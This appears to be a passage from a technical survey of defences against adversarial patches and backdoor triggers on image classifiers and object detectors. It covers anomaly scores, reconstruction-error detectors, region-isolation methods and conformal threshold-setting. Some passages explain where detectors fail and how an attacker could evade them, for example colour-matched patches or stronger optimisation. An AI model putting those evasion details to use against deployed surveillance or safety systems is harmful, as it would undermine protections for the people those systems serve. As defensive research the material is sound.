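Suppose one cluster in an early layer contains 90% buses and 10% cars, and another contains 20% buses and 80% cars. An image that belongs 75% to the first cluster and 25% to the second gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725 for "bus" and 0.275 for "car".

MACS does this for every chosen layer and puts the estimates side by side in a table G, with a row for each label and a column for each layer. With 100 classes, the table had 13 columns for VGG16 and 25 for ViT-B/16. For each label, MACS also builds a typical table P by adding up the tables of training images that the network labelled correctly and with high confidence, then rescaling each column to add up to 1. The confidence score is the cosine similarity between the new image's table and the typical table for the label the network predicted. The anomaly score is one minus this:

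S(x) = 1 − (the sum of P × G over all entries) / (‖P‖ ‖G‖).

Suppose the image above is a bus that an attacker has made the network label "car". The last layer gives 0.05 for "bus" and 0.95 for "car", which is typical for a car. The early layer gives 0.725 and 0.275, but for a car it typically gives 0.4 and 0.6. With only these two layers, the similarity is 0.93, compared with 1 for a perfect match. It drops further if more layers differ from what is typical for a car.

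MACS does the expensive work once, on the labelled training set. Its running costs are compared with those of the other scores below.

| Score | What the operator stores | Measured cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or energy | Nothing | Almost nothing beyond running the model |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | A mean for each class and one covariance matrix | An extra 0.06 times the model's own running time on ViT-B/16; an extra 1.2 times on VGG16, where the score also adjusts the pixels (Capelli and colleagues) |
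| Mahalanobis, many layers | The same for each layer, and the layer weights | An extra 25 to 47 times (Capelli and colleagues) |
| Nearest neighbour | The features of every reference image | About 15 times as long as softmax in total, with 50,000 stored images (Gursoy and Mansard) |
| MACS | Directions, clusters and label shares for each layer, and a typical table for each class | An extra 0.95 times on ViT-B/16 and 2.8 times on VGG16 (Capelli and colleagues) |

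Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on four attacks that slightly alter every pixel, counting only the images on which the attack succeeded. Two of the attacks stop when the wrong label is barely ahead. This leaves the network's confidence low, so the softmax score detected them well, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96. The other two push the network towards a confident wrong answer. On these, the softmax score's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56, while MACS reached 0.78 to 0.87.

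Despite those AUROCs, MACS missed 73% to 77% of the high-confidence attacks on VGG16 and 51% to 53% on ViT-B/16 when the threshold let through 95% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly. MACS was also slightly worse than softmax at picking out the network's mistakes on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.87 on VGG16 and 0.87 against 0.90 on ViT-B/16. None of the attacks was confined to a patch, so it is still unknown how well MACS would detect patches.

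These scores need adapting for an object detector, because a frame can contain many objects and has no single label. The operator could run a separate classifier on each frame, or take features from the object detector and compare them with their nearest neighbours among clean frames or with a single mean for all clean frames. A feature score still works when a hiding attack has removed every box. A patch optimised against the object detector may not affect a separate classifier at all, in which case the classifier's confidence will be of little use for detecting the attack.

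### What happens when the attack stays inside a square

A masked attack changes only the pixels inside a square. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used one in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* to test 16 scores that can be added to a trained classifier. They placed a 60-by-60-pixel square at a random position on each ImageNet picture, covering about 7% of the area at the usual input size. They then changed the colours inside it step by step to increase the classifier's error, with no limit on how visible the result was. The attack made ResNet-50 mislabel 98.5% of the images.

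The attack is a reasonable stand-in for a patch, but it is easier to carry out because it optimises a new pattern for every image. A printed patch has to work in many scenes and remain effective when photographed.

On these images, the AUROC was 0.11 for energy, 0.22 for softmax, 0.48 for nearest neighbour and 0.90 for Mahalanobis. Fourteen of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. With the energy score, a random attacked image looked more normal than a random clean one 89% of the time.

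The two-class example shows how this can happen. An attacker who starts from an image of class A and keeps increasing the logit of B moves the features past the boundary at f₁ = 2, past the mean of B at f₁ = 4, and on towards (8, 0). Few clean images lie that far out, so few have such high confidence. If every attacked image ended up at (8, 0), a clean image would have higher confidence than an attacked one in only about 1 in 30,000 comparisons, and the AUROC of the softmax score would be about 0.00003. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score would be above 0.999, since almost every clean image is closer to its class mean. An attack that stopped at f₁ = 2.1 would instead give the image low confidence and an unremarkable distance from the mean of B.

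Reversing the score, so that low energy raises the alarm, would turn the AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89 for this attack. But the detector would then flag the clean images that the network recognises best, pass most unfamiliar ones, and miss a gentler attack.

The 0.90 for Mahalanobis is encouraging, but it comes from one network and one dataset, and a variant of the same score reached only 0.51 on the same images. With 8-by-8 squares on the small CIFAR-10 images, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.70, behind energy at 0.74 and softmax and nearest neighbour at 0.75. On CIFAR-100 it was close to chance, at 0.51. As the two-class example would suggest, it also did no better than chance on ImageNet against DeepFool, which alters the whole image but only just crosses the boundary.

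### The 2026 results

Gursoy and Mansard repeated the masked attack in 2026, again with a 60-pixel square. They compared their own score, TriScore, with 15 existing ones on the same four networks they had used for unfamiliar collections. Each cell below gives the AUROC for unfamiliar images, then the AUROC for masked attacks.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
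| Softmax | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.87 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.63 |
| Energy | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.65 |
| TriScore | 0.80 / 0.61 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.68 |

How well a score detects unfamiliar images is a poor guide to how well it detects masked attacks. On ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.97 for pictures of textures, but only 0.56 when a garish pattern filled a square in an otherwise ordinary photograph.

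None of the four scores in the table had an AUROC below 0.5, although six of the other 12 did on ResNet-50. The lowest was GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient inside the network, at 0.40. Energy's AUROC on ResNet-50 was 0.53, far above the 0.11 that Lorenz and colleagues found with the same type of network, dataset and size of square. The square probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two papers' results differ just as much for an attack that alters the whole picture. With the same limit on how much each pixel could change, energy's AUROC was 0.001 in the 2024 paper and 0.49 in the 2026 paper.

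The gap may exist because the earlier attacks pushed the network's confidence higher. Gursoy and Mansard's masked attack took 40 steps of 0.01 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so no colour value could change by more than 0.4. Different trained copies of ResNet-50 might also explain some of the gap. If attack strength is the main cause, an attacker who optimises for longer could make the softmax and energy scores perform worse than the 2026 figures suggest. Gursoy and Mansard didn't include the Mahalanobis score, so the best result from 2024 still needs checking on newer networks.

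### Combining several scores

TriScore combines three signals because an attack that leaves one looking normal may still disturb another. The first is the energy after subtracting each class's average logit. The second, −log(Δ²/‖∇Δ‖²), measures how easily the label could change. Here Δ is the margin, defined as the largest logit minus the average of the next four, and ∇Δ is its gradient with respect to the features. This signal is high when a small change in the features would remove the margin. The third measures how much the network's probabilities for the original image differ from those for a mirror image and a slightly cropped version.

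Up to 5,000 clean images provide the mean and standard deviation of each signal, which TriScore uses to put all three on the same scale. A plain average could hide a single strong signal, so TriScore gives more weight to any signal that exceeds its usual range. If r_j is the amount by which signal j exceeds its cut-off, or zero if it doesn't, the weight is

w_j = exp(r_j/0.6) / (exp(r₁/0.6) + exp(r₂/0.6) + exp(r₃/0.6)).

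Suppose two signals are exactly average and the third is 2 standard deviations above average, with a cut-off at 0.5. The third signal exceeds the cut-off by 1.5, which gives it a weight of 0.86 and makes the combined score 1.72. A plain average would give 0.67. This weighting raised the average AUROC across ten attacks and the four networks from 0.62 to 0.66, but made almost no difference on unfamiliar images.

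On masked attacks, TriScore beat the three simpler scores in the table on every network, though it beat energy on RegNet by less than 0.01. GEN, which needs less computation and is based on how spread out the probabilities are, did better than TriScore on both transformers, with 0.74 on ViT-B/16 and 0.73 on Swin-T. On ResNet-50, the comparison with mirrored and cropped images reached about 0.65 by itself, and adding the other two signals lowered the result. TriScore also runs the network three times and computes three gradients per image.

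With AUROCs this low, TriScore raises very few useful alarms. To catch 95% of the masked attacks, it would have to flag between 71% and 88% of clean images, depending on the network. Gursoy and Mansard also pooled their ten attacks, most of which altered the whole image, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. TriScore then caught 13% of the attacked images on ResNet-50, 11% on RegNet, 6% on ViT-B/16 and 7% on Swin-T. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught 5%. On all four networks, TriScore's best single signal caught more attacks than the combined score. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points on ResNet-50, but on RegNet the single signal caught 17% and the combined score 11%.

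All ten attacks targeted only the classifier, so an attacker who also targets the score could do even better. A patch may also be much smaller in a real camera's view. The square in these tests covers about 7% of the picture, while a 40 cm patch in a widescreen view 10 metres across covers about 0.3%, so a whole-image score has far less to detect.

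## Scoring each region of the image

A patch of 25 by 25 pixels covers only 0.6% of an image of 320 by 320. Suppose a detector measures some kind of error at every pixel, and the error averages 1 in the clean parts of the image and 10 inside the patch. The average over the whole image is then

0.9939 × 1 + 0.0061 × 10 ≈ 1.055.

A tenfold error inside the patch raises the score of the whole image by about 5.5%. Clean frames can easily differ by more than that, for example when a lorry parks in front of a blank wall.

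If the detector averages over a 25-by-25 region instead, and the region coincides with the patch, the score is 10. Detectors built to find patches therefore tend to score each region separately and keep the largest value:

S(x) = max over regions R of s_R(x).

*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) makes the same argument for small defects in product photographs, and divides each photograph into 100 regions. When the largest value is kept, a clean image also has many chances to score high, so the threshold has to allow for this.

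The position of the regions matters too. On a fixed grid, a patch may lie across the corner where four regions meet, so that each contains a quarter of it. Each region's average score is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 instead of 10. Sliding the region across the image one pixel at a time avoids this problem, but raises the number of regions in a 320-by-320 image from about 160 to 296 × 296 = 87,616.

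Some detectors score how unusual a region is by comparing it with clean images collected beforehand, and others compare it with the rest of the same image.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt images match the originals as closely as possible. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images, such as smooth skies and edges that continue in a straight line. Anything that breaks these regularities should look blurred or have the wrong colours in the rebuilt image.

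The reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. If four pixels of asphalt have brightness 100, 102, 99 and 101, and are rebuilt as 101, 101, 100 and 100, the average error is 1. Four pixels of a black-and-white pattern with brightness 0, 255, 0 and 255 might be rebuilt as 100, 150, 100 and 150, for an average error of 102.5.

The reconstruction error is calculated from the image's appearance, without using the vision model under attack. The same method can flag an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger, provided the pattern is hard to reconstruct.

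Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, turned this idea into a simple detector, *AutoDetect*. They built it to find backdoor triggers in images before a military object detector is trained on them. AutoDetect screens a stored dataset, but the same steps would work on frames from a camera.

They first trained an autoencoder on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then ran it on a smaller set of clean images from the dataset they wanted to screen, and averaged the errors over a 25-by-25 region that slides one pixel at a time. To all these region errors they fitted a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s. For a new image, AutoDetect finds the largest region error q and calculates what share of the fitted distribution lies below it:

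share = Φ((q − m)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is 4 and s is 2, for example, a largest error of 9 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and exceeds 99.4% of the distribution. AutoDetect flags the image if the share is above a threshold, which Liezenga and colleagues suggest setting at 0.95 or higher.

Only the distribution has to be fitted to the dataset under test. For MilCivVeh, a set of 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, it was fitted to 99 images. Training the autoencoder on the dataset under test, instead of on everyday photographs, did not improve detection. An operator could therefore use an existing autoencoder and fit the distribution to about a hundred frames checked by hand.

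### How well AutoDetect found the triggers

Liezenga and colleagues tested every image twice, once clean and once with a colourful 25-by-25 trigger at a random position. They blended the trigger into the image at 80% strength to imitate changes in lighting and make it slightly less conspicuous. Because the clean and triggered images show the same scenes, a difference in scores can only come from the trigger.

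They compared AutoDetect with PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and with PaDiM, a method for finding defects in factory products. These are the AUROCs:

| Dataset | AutoDetect | PaDiM | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 0.965 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| VOC2007 (everyday photographs) | 0.970 | 0.555 | 0.725 |
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | 0.538 | 0.902 |

At a threshold of 0.95, AutoDetect classified 95% of the VOC2007 images correctly. The figures for PAD are less certain. PAD was designed to locate and remove patches, so Liezenga and colleagues had to convert its output into a single score. It also ran so slowly that they tested it on only 10% of the MS COCO images and 25% of the VOC2007 images.

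This test didn't measure whether the trigger could fool a model. In separate experiments, the same team trained YOLOv3 on MilCivVeh with 30% of the training images poisoned. The trigger then produced the attacker's label in only 17% to 29% of test images. The rate was often just as high for clean images, so the wrong labels in the training data may have done more harm than the trigger.

### Why factory inspection methods fail here

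PaDiM passes the clean images through a pretrained network and collects features at every position in the image. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features at each position, then scores each region of a new image by its distance from the Gaussian for that position. This is the Mahalanobis distance again, but with one Gaussian for each position instead of one mean for each class.

In a factory, this works because every photograph shows the same product in the same place. If the thread of a bolt always appears near the top left, the features there hardly vary, and those of a small scratch lie far outside the Gaussian. In a collection of holiday photographs, the top left may show sky, a face or a bookshelf. The Gaussian has to be wide enough to cover all of them, so the features of an adversarial patch may also fall inside it.

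PatchCore, another inspection method, compares regions regardless of their position in the image. It stores features from the regions of clean images and measures the distance from a new region to the nearest stored one. To save memory, it keeps only a small selection of features, 1% in this test, chosen to represent the rest. Liezenga and colleagues reproduced PatchCore's good results on factory images, but on MS COCO its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. They suspect that such a small selection cannot represent scenes this varied. An ordinary region may then be far from every stored feature, so a large distance would not reliably indicate a patch.

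Both methods were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they were given only part of the MS COCO training set. PatchCore used more than 100 gigabytes of memory, so it was given only 5% of the images, and PaDiM was given 10%. But PaDiM did even worse on the much smaller MilCivVeh than on MS COCO, so lack of memory probably doesn't fully explain its poor results.

Images from a fixed surveillance camera vary more than images from a factory but less than those in a photo collection, because the wall and lamp posts stay in place while cars and people move in front of them. PaDiM might do much better on these images than on MS COCO, at least in the parts of the frame where little happens. However, a hiding patch usually appears on a person, where the scene varies most.

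### The size and pattern of the trigger

Liezenga and colleagues repeated the MS COCO test with different region and trigger sizes. The table gives some of the AUROCs, with the trigger width in pixels at the top.

| Width of region | Trigger: 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.803 | 0.860 |
| 15 | 0.508 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.853 | 0.927 |
| 25 | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.951 |
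| 40 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.755 | 0.986 |

For every trigger size, regions of that same size worked best. Larger regions do worse because they dilute the trigger's error. A 10-pixel trigger fills 16% of a 25-pixel region, so a tenfold error inside the trigger raises the region's average to only 2.44 times the usual level. The largest average among the nearly 88,000 regions of a clean image may well be higher than that.

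Small regions have a different problem. The AUROC is only 0.803 for 10-pixel regions, even though they fit inside a 25-pixel trigger. In a clean image, a region that small can lie entirely within the lettering on a sign or a clump of leaves, where the autoencoder also makes large errors. A larger region usually includes some plainer background, which lowers its average error.

In a camera view 10 metres across, a 40 cm patch takes up 4% of the width, which is about 13 pixels if the operator shrinks the frame to 320 pixels wide. For triggers of 10 and 15 pixels, even a region of the right size reached only 0.632 and 0.831. At 1,280 pixels wide, the same patch would be 51 pixels across. The operator should therefore avoid shrinking frames more than necessary, although scoring larger frames takes longer. Trying several region sizes would also make sense, since nobody knows how far away an attacker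 will stand, but each added size gives clean frames more chances to score high.

The trigger's pattern also affected detection. Of three triggers, a checkerboard was the easiest to detect and a picture of a banana was the hardest. Liezenga and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since the checkerboard consists entirely of sharp edges, while the banana had a plain white border. A naturalistic patch may also be harder to detect, because smooth areas and familiar shapes are easier to rebuild. Liezenga and colleagues inserted all these triggers digitally, so the results don't show how well detection works on a pattern that has been printed and photographed.

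### Training an autoencoder to fail

An autoencoder trained only on clean images may still learn to copy whatever it receives. It would then reconstruct a patch nearly as well as a clean region, so the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the patch. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents NutNet, a defence designed to prevent this. NutNet covers suspicious areas of each frame before an object detector receives it.

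NutNet cuts a 416-by-416 frame into 1,024 regions of 13 by 13 pixels. Lin and colleagues chose this size because they found that patches in earlier attacks generally had to be at least a thirtieth of the image's height to work. Each region goes through the autoencoder on its own, so clean surroundings cannot mask a patch. The autoencoder has only about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million in earlier networks for locating patches.

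During training, the autoencoder receives clean images and copies of them with blocks of random noise pasted on. It is trained to reproduce the clean images, as autoencoders usually are, but to output noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for the altered copies. It therefore learns to output noise when something in the input looks wrong.

This procedure uses abnormal examples but no patches. Lin and colleagues found that random noise was enough to make the autoencoder fail on real patches, even though they look quite different from noise. Uniform noise worked about as well as Gaussian noise.

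NutNet next selects which pixels to cover. It marks every region whose average error exceeds one threshold, then greys out only the pixels in those regions whose own error exceeds a second threshold. Using both thresholds follows the outline of a tilted or round patch better than covering whole squares would, and it leaves odd pixels uncovered in regions that otherwise look normal.

Both steps are necessary. On clean photographs of people, YOLOv3's average precision was 0.961 without NutNet and 0.951 with it. Covering whole regions instead lowered the precision to 0.912, and covering every pixel that had a large error, anywhere in the image, lowered it to 0.895.

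### What NutNet achieved

Lin and colleagues tested NutNet on six object detectors. Under hiding attacks, it raised average precision from 49.3% to 72.6% on average. Under appearing attacks, where a high value means the detector reports the attacker's nonexistent object, it lowered average precision from 80.1% to 2.0%.

They also tested printed patches on video. A 40 cm hiding patch made YOLOv2 miss the person in 83% of frames without NutNet and 0.7% with it. NutNet also cut the success rate of a pattern that YOLOv2 detected as a stop sign from 96.3% to zero. They filmed each patch for a little over 40 seconds, so these rates come from many frames but few scenes.

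Much of the remaining loss under hiding attacks comes from covering part of the person. With patches of the usual size, YOLOv2 defended by NutNet had an average precision of 0.762, compared with 0.798 when Lin and colleagues replaced the patch with a plain grey square. With patches twice as wide, the figures were 0.344 and 0.334. NutNet had removed the effect of the wider patch's pattern, but a person behind a grey square that large is still hard to recognise.

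Naturalistic patches were harder to remove. NutNet raised YOLOv2's average precision from 0.310 to 0.780 on the ordinary patch that Thys and colleagues designed, but only from 0.637 to 0.708 on a naturalistic one. The naturalistic patch did little damage to YOLOv4 without the defense, and NutNet slightly lowered average precision, from 0.877 to 0.851.

Lin and colleagues put the average performance loss on clean images at 0.4%, but the effect differed between detectors. On photographs of people, the largest loss was 1.9 percentage points, for the detector SSD, while another detector, DETR, gained 6.7 points. YOLOv2's average precision on clean images was 0.800 with the strictest pair of thresholds they tried and 0.877 with the most lenient. But the most lenient pair let many appearing attacks through, and average precision on those attacks rose from 0 to 0.457.

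NutNet adds about 8% to the object detector's processing time per frame, so it could run on live video. Most of its failures on outdoor photographs of printed patches were in poor light. Lin and colleagues consider these failures acceptable because the patches also lost most of their effect in the dark.

NutNet repairs the image instead of raising an alarm, so none of these results is a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. An operator could use the largest region error as an anomaly score, but average precision does not show how well that score would separate attacked frames from clean ones. The designers also ran these tests themselves, so independent comparisons are a better guide to how NutNet ranks against other defences.

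### Comparing a region with the rest of the image

A detector can look for a patch by comparing each region with the rest of the same image, so it needs no collection of clean images. For example, a patch on a coat may look out of place beside the asphalt and cars of a car park, even to someone who has never seen that car park. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) presents a three-step defence of this kind.

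ODDR first cuts the image into overlapping fragments of 20 by 20 pixels, moving 10 pixels at a time. A 224-by-224 image gives 441 fragments. Each fragment has 400 pixels with three colour values each, so it becomes a list of 1,200 numbers.

The second step looks for unusual fragments with an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate one item from the others. The program randomly picks one of the 1,200 numbers and a threshold between its lowest and highest values across the fragments, then divides the fragments into those below and those above. It keeps dividing each group in the same way.

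Suppose the number it picks is the brightness of one pixel, which is between 90 and 110 in every fragment except one, where it is 250. A random cut between 90 and 250 has an 87.5% chance of falling above 110, which isolates the odd fragment immediately. A fragment in the middle of the group would need many more cuts.

The program repeats this with hundreds of random sets of cuts, called trees, each using 30% of the fragments. If h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate a fragment and c is the number expected for a typical one, the anomaly score is

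s = 2^(−h/c).

For a tree with 132 fragments (30% of 441), c is about 8.9. A fragment that takes 8.9 cuts gets a score of 0.5, and one that takes 4 gets 0.73. The score approaches 1 as the number of cuts approaches zero.

In the main experiments, ODDR marks the 15% to 20% of fragments with the highest scores and looks for places where many of them overlap. It marks this share in every image, including clean ones, much as the store in Balachandran's experiments had to accept some inputs from every batch. The clustering removes scattered fragments, but an operator who wanted an alarm would need a different rule, such as a threshold on the highest score.

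The third step weakens the suspicious area without blanking it out. ODDR takes a square around the highest-scoring fragment in each cluster and applies singular value decomposition, the technique that MACS uses on a network's weights. Here it rewrites the pixel values M as a sum of layers in order of importance:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and σ gives the layer's weight. The early layers contain the broad shapes, and the later ones add detail. ODDR keeps only enough of the early layers to make up about 70% to 85% of the total weight. This removes much of the detail the attack depends on, but if the square has landed on a harmless object, the classifier may still recognise that object. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this improved results on ImageNet by up to 15% compared with filling the square with a single value.

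### ODDR's results and the matched patch

Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152, an image classifier, from 81.2% to 39.3%, and ODDR raised it back to 79.1%. LAVAN, another patch attack, lowered accuracy to 10.1%, and ODDR raised it back to 74.1%. On clean images, ODDR lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The results hardly changed as the patch grew from 38 to 50 pixels across.

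Chattopadhyay and colleagues tuned ODDR's most important settings for the best result in each experiment. An operator who doesn't know which patch to expect can't do that, so ODDR would probably perform worse in deployment.

ODDR raised average precision for detecting people, under attack with the patch from Thys and colleagues, from 39% to about 82% on INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs, and from 32% to 94% on CASIA, which shows people indoors. The exact percentages match 11 and 23 people out of 28 on INRIA, and 10 and 29 out of 31 on CASIA. If the test sets were that small, detecting a few more or fewer people would change the results noticeably. On naturalistic patches, average precision with ODDR was 65% on INRIA and 87.5% on CASIA.

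Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried to defeat ODDR with a patch that resembles the rest of the image. Because an isolation forest consists of yes-or-no cuts, the usual gradient method doesn't work on it, so they limited the patch's colours instead. They took random fragments of clean images and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. The patch's mean had to stay within 0.5 of the fragments' mean, and its standard deviation had to be between one and two times theirs.

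The limits made the patch harder to find. Without them, fragments on the patch had formed a separate group, far from the others in Mahalanobis distance, but under the limits the two groups merged.

But the matched patch was also much weaker. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 78% to 73%, whereas Brown and colleagues' unrestricted patch lowered it to 38.8%. With ODDR on, accuracy under the matched patch was 76%.

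This result supports the idea that a patch must look odd to work, but it is only one attempt on one network. Many patterns share the same mean and spread, from a smooth gradient to random speckles, and the attack may not have found the most harmful of them. The limits also reflected what the designers thought ODDR responds to, and an attacker might do better by testing patches against the actual scores. A person in the car park could also use a larger patch to make up for its weakness.

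### A faster version for small computers

Cameras and robots often have little computing power to spare for a defence. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same three steps for such devices. It runs on the CPU while the vision model runs on the GPU.

PatchBlock cuts the image into larger pieces, 50 pixels across, and measures how much each has in common with its neighbours. The measure is mutual information. If x is a pixel value in one piece and y a pixel value in its neighbour, it is

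I = the sum over all x and y of p(x, y) log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

When knowing x reveals nothing about y, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y) and the sum is zero. Neighbouring pieces of a photograph usually share some information, because a wall or a road continues from one to the next. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' example, the pieces that overlapped the patch had unusually high values. Comparing each piece only with its neighbours, instead of with the whole image, cut the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

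They also changed the isolation forest. The program looks for a cut that leaves two groups with very different averages and little variation inside each, instead of cutting at random. Such a cut is more likely to separate the patch from everything else, so the program needs fewer cuts. The last step is the same as in ODDR.

Under Brown and colleagues' attack, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3% to 68.7% and the transformer ViT-16's from 0% to 77.9%. Without an attack, the two networks had accuracies of 79.5% and 83.9%. ODDR achieved a higher accuracy with ResNet-50, 75.6%, but against a much weaker attack that left the undefended network with 38.8%.

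PatchBlock took 0.32 seconds per image on the smallest device, compared with 0.43 for ODDR. It took 1.4 seconds on the larger images used for person detection, which is too slow to check every frame of a video. An operator could check one frame every two seconds, because someone crossing a car park stays in view for longer than that.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but they don't report accuracy on clean images processed by PatchBlock. They didn't test an adaptive attack. Their person-detection results on INRIA, 14.28% and 92.86%, match 2 and 13 people out of 14, so that test may have been very small.

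### Posters, hedges and very large patches

Suppose a cinema puts up a film poster on the car-park wall. On the first day, a detector that uses clean images may flag the poster because those images don't contain it, and a detector that uses only the current image may flag it because it looks unlike the concrete around it. The first detector can adapt once the operator adds new frames to the clean images, but the second doesn't use earlier images, so it may keep flagging the poster every day.

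How well the first kind adapts depends on how it uses the new frames. PaDiM has a separate distribution for each position, so it can learn that a poster is normal on that part of the wall and still flag one on somebody's chest. AutoDetect combines the errors from all positions into one distribution. If the poster has the largest error in every frame, the operator can stop the false alarms only by raising the threshold above that error, and the detector will then miss any patch it reconstructs with less error than the poster.

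A dense hedge is difficult to score for reasons that depend on the method. An autoencoder may reconstruct the leaves badly even after training on thousands of hedges, because it compresses its input into a short list of numbers that cannot record every leaf's position. A method that compares each region with the rest of the image scores a single bush against a bare wall as unusual. If a hedge fills the background, the same method scores it as normal, but may also miss a patch with a similar texture.

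Some defences appear to do worse on busy scenes. Jedi covers areas where the pixel values vary a great deal, and in Lin and colleagues' tests it sometimes covered the background and left the patch uncovered. On clean MS COCO images, Jedi lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 0.380 to 0.211, while NutNet lowered it only to 0.377. PAD, which also judges a region by its surroundings, had an AUROC of 0.902 on the military vehicles but only 0.633 on the more varied scenes of MS COCO.

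A very large patch should be easy to find by comparison with clean images, since many regions lie entirely inside it. With 15-pixel regions, AutoDetect's AUROC rose from 0.831 for a 15-pixel trigger to 0.927 for a 40-pixel one. Comparing regions within the same image may fail, because it assumes that unusual regions are rare. If someone in patterned clothing walks up to the camera and fills 60 of 100 regions, the 40 showing the car park become the minority, and an isolation forest may mark those instead. The largest patch in ODDR's tests covered about 5% of a 224-by-224 image, so the tests don't show how large a patch must be before this happens.

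Comparing regions within the same image works better when the weather changes than comparing them with past footage. When snow covers the whole car park, most regions change together, so a patch can still stand out. A detector that learned from July footage may raise an alarm for the snow itself.

An operator could run both kinds of detector and raise an alarm only when they agree on a region. This should remove many false alarms about the old poster, which is familiar from earlier frames, and about the snow, which looks like the rest of the image. But the combined system would miss any patch that either detector misses, including a very large one. If missed attacks matter more than false alarms, the operator could raise an alarm when either detector flags a region, and accept the false alarms of both.

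Scoring by region also locates the unusual area, so the alarm can include an enlarged picture of it. A guard can then quickly see whether it is a film poster on a wall or a garish square on somebody's chest. A naturalistic patch on a T-shirt would be harder to judge, even for the guard.

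## Setting the threshold

The scores described so far use different scales, so a score of 4.7 means little until the operator knows how clean frames from the same camera score. The operator can learn this from a calibration set of clean images that were not used to build the score. Balachandran set thresholds from training data instead and got nearly twice the intended false-alarm rate.

The operator first chooses a target false-alarm rate a, then scores n calibration images and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank

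k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

With 999 calibration images and a target of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so nine of the images score above the threshold.

This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach a guaranteed error rate to almost any score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee for outlier detection as

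Pr[a new clean image raises an alarm] ≤ a.

This holds because, if nothing sets a new clean image apart from the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. The n + 1 in the formula counts the new image.

This argument doesn't depend on how the score works. Even a random score would raise an alarm on 1% of clean images, but it would also detect only 1% of attacked ones.

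With only 50 calibration images, k is 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to 51. There is no 51st score, so the detector can keep the guarantee only by never raising an alarm. If the operator uses the highest of the 50 scores instead, the false-alarm rate will average 1/51, or about 2%. A target of 1% requires at least 99 images, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

### What the guarantee assumes

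The calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The condition fails when the calibration frames are from July and the new frame is from January, or when the calibration set contains attacked images.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the long-run error rate for a single set. If l is (n + 1)a rounded down, and no two scores are equal, then

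false-alarm rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l).

For a target of 1%, this gives the following ranges.

| Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Range containing the actual false-alarm rate nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 299 | 297 | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| 999 | 990 | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 9,900 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration images are enough for most purposes. In their example, the target error rate is 10%, and the actual rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With a 1% target and the same number of images, the actual rate can differ from the target by a much larger proportion.

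*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on robot control, uses the Beta distribution to plan how much calibration data to collect. The same distribution can help an operator decide whether to use a higher-ranked score as the threshold. If the threshold is the 995th of 999 scores instead of the 990th, the false-alarm rate averages 0.5% and has a more than 95% chance of being below 1%. With 299 images, the operator would have to use the highest score to get a chance above 95%.

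### No alarms in 300 images

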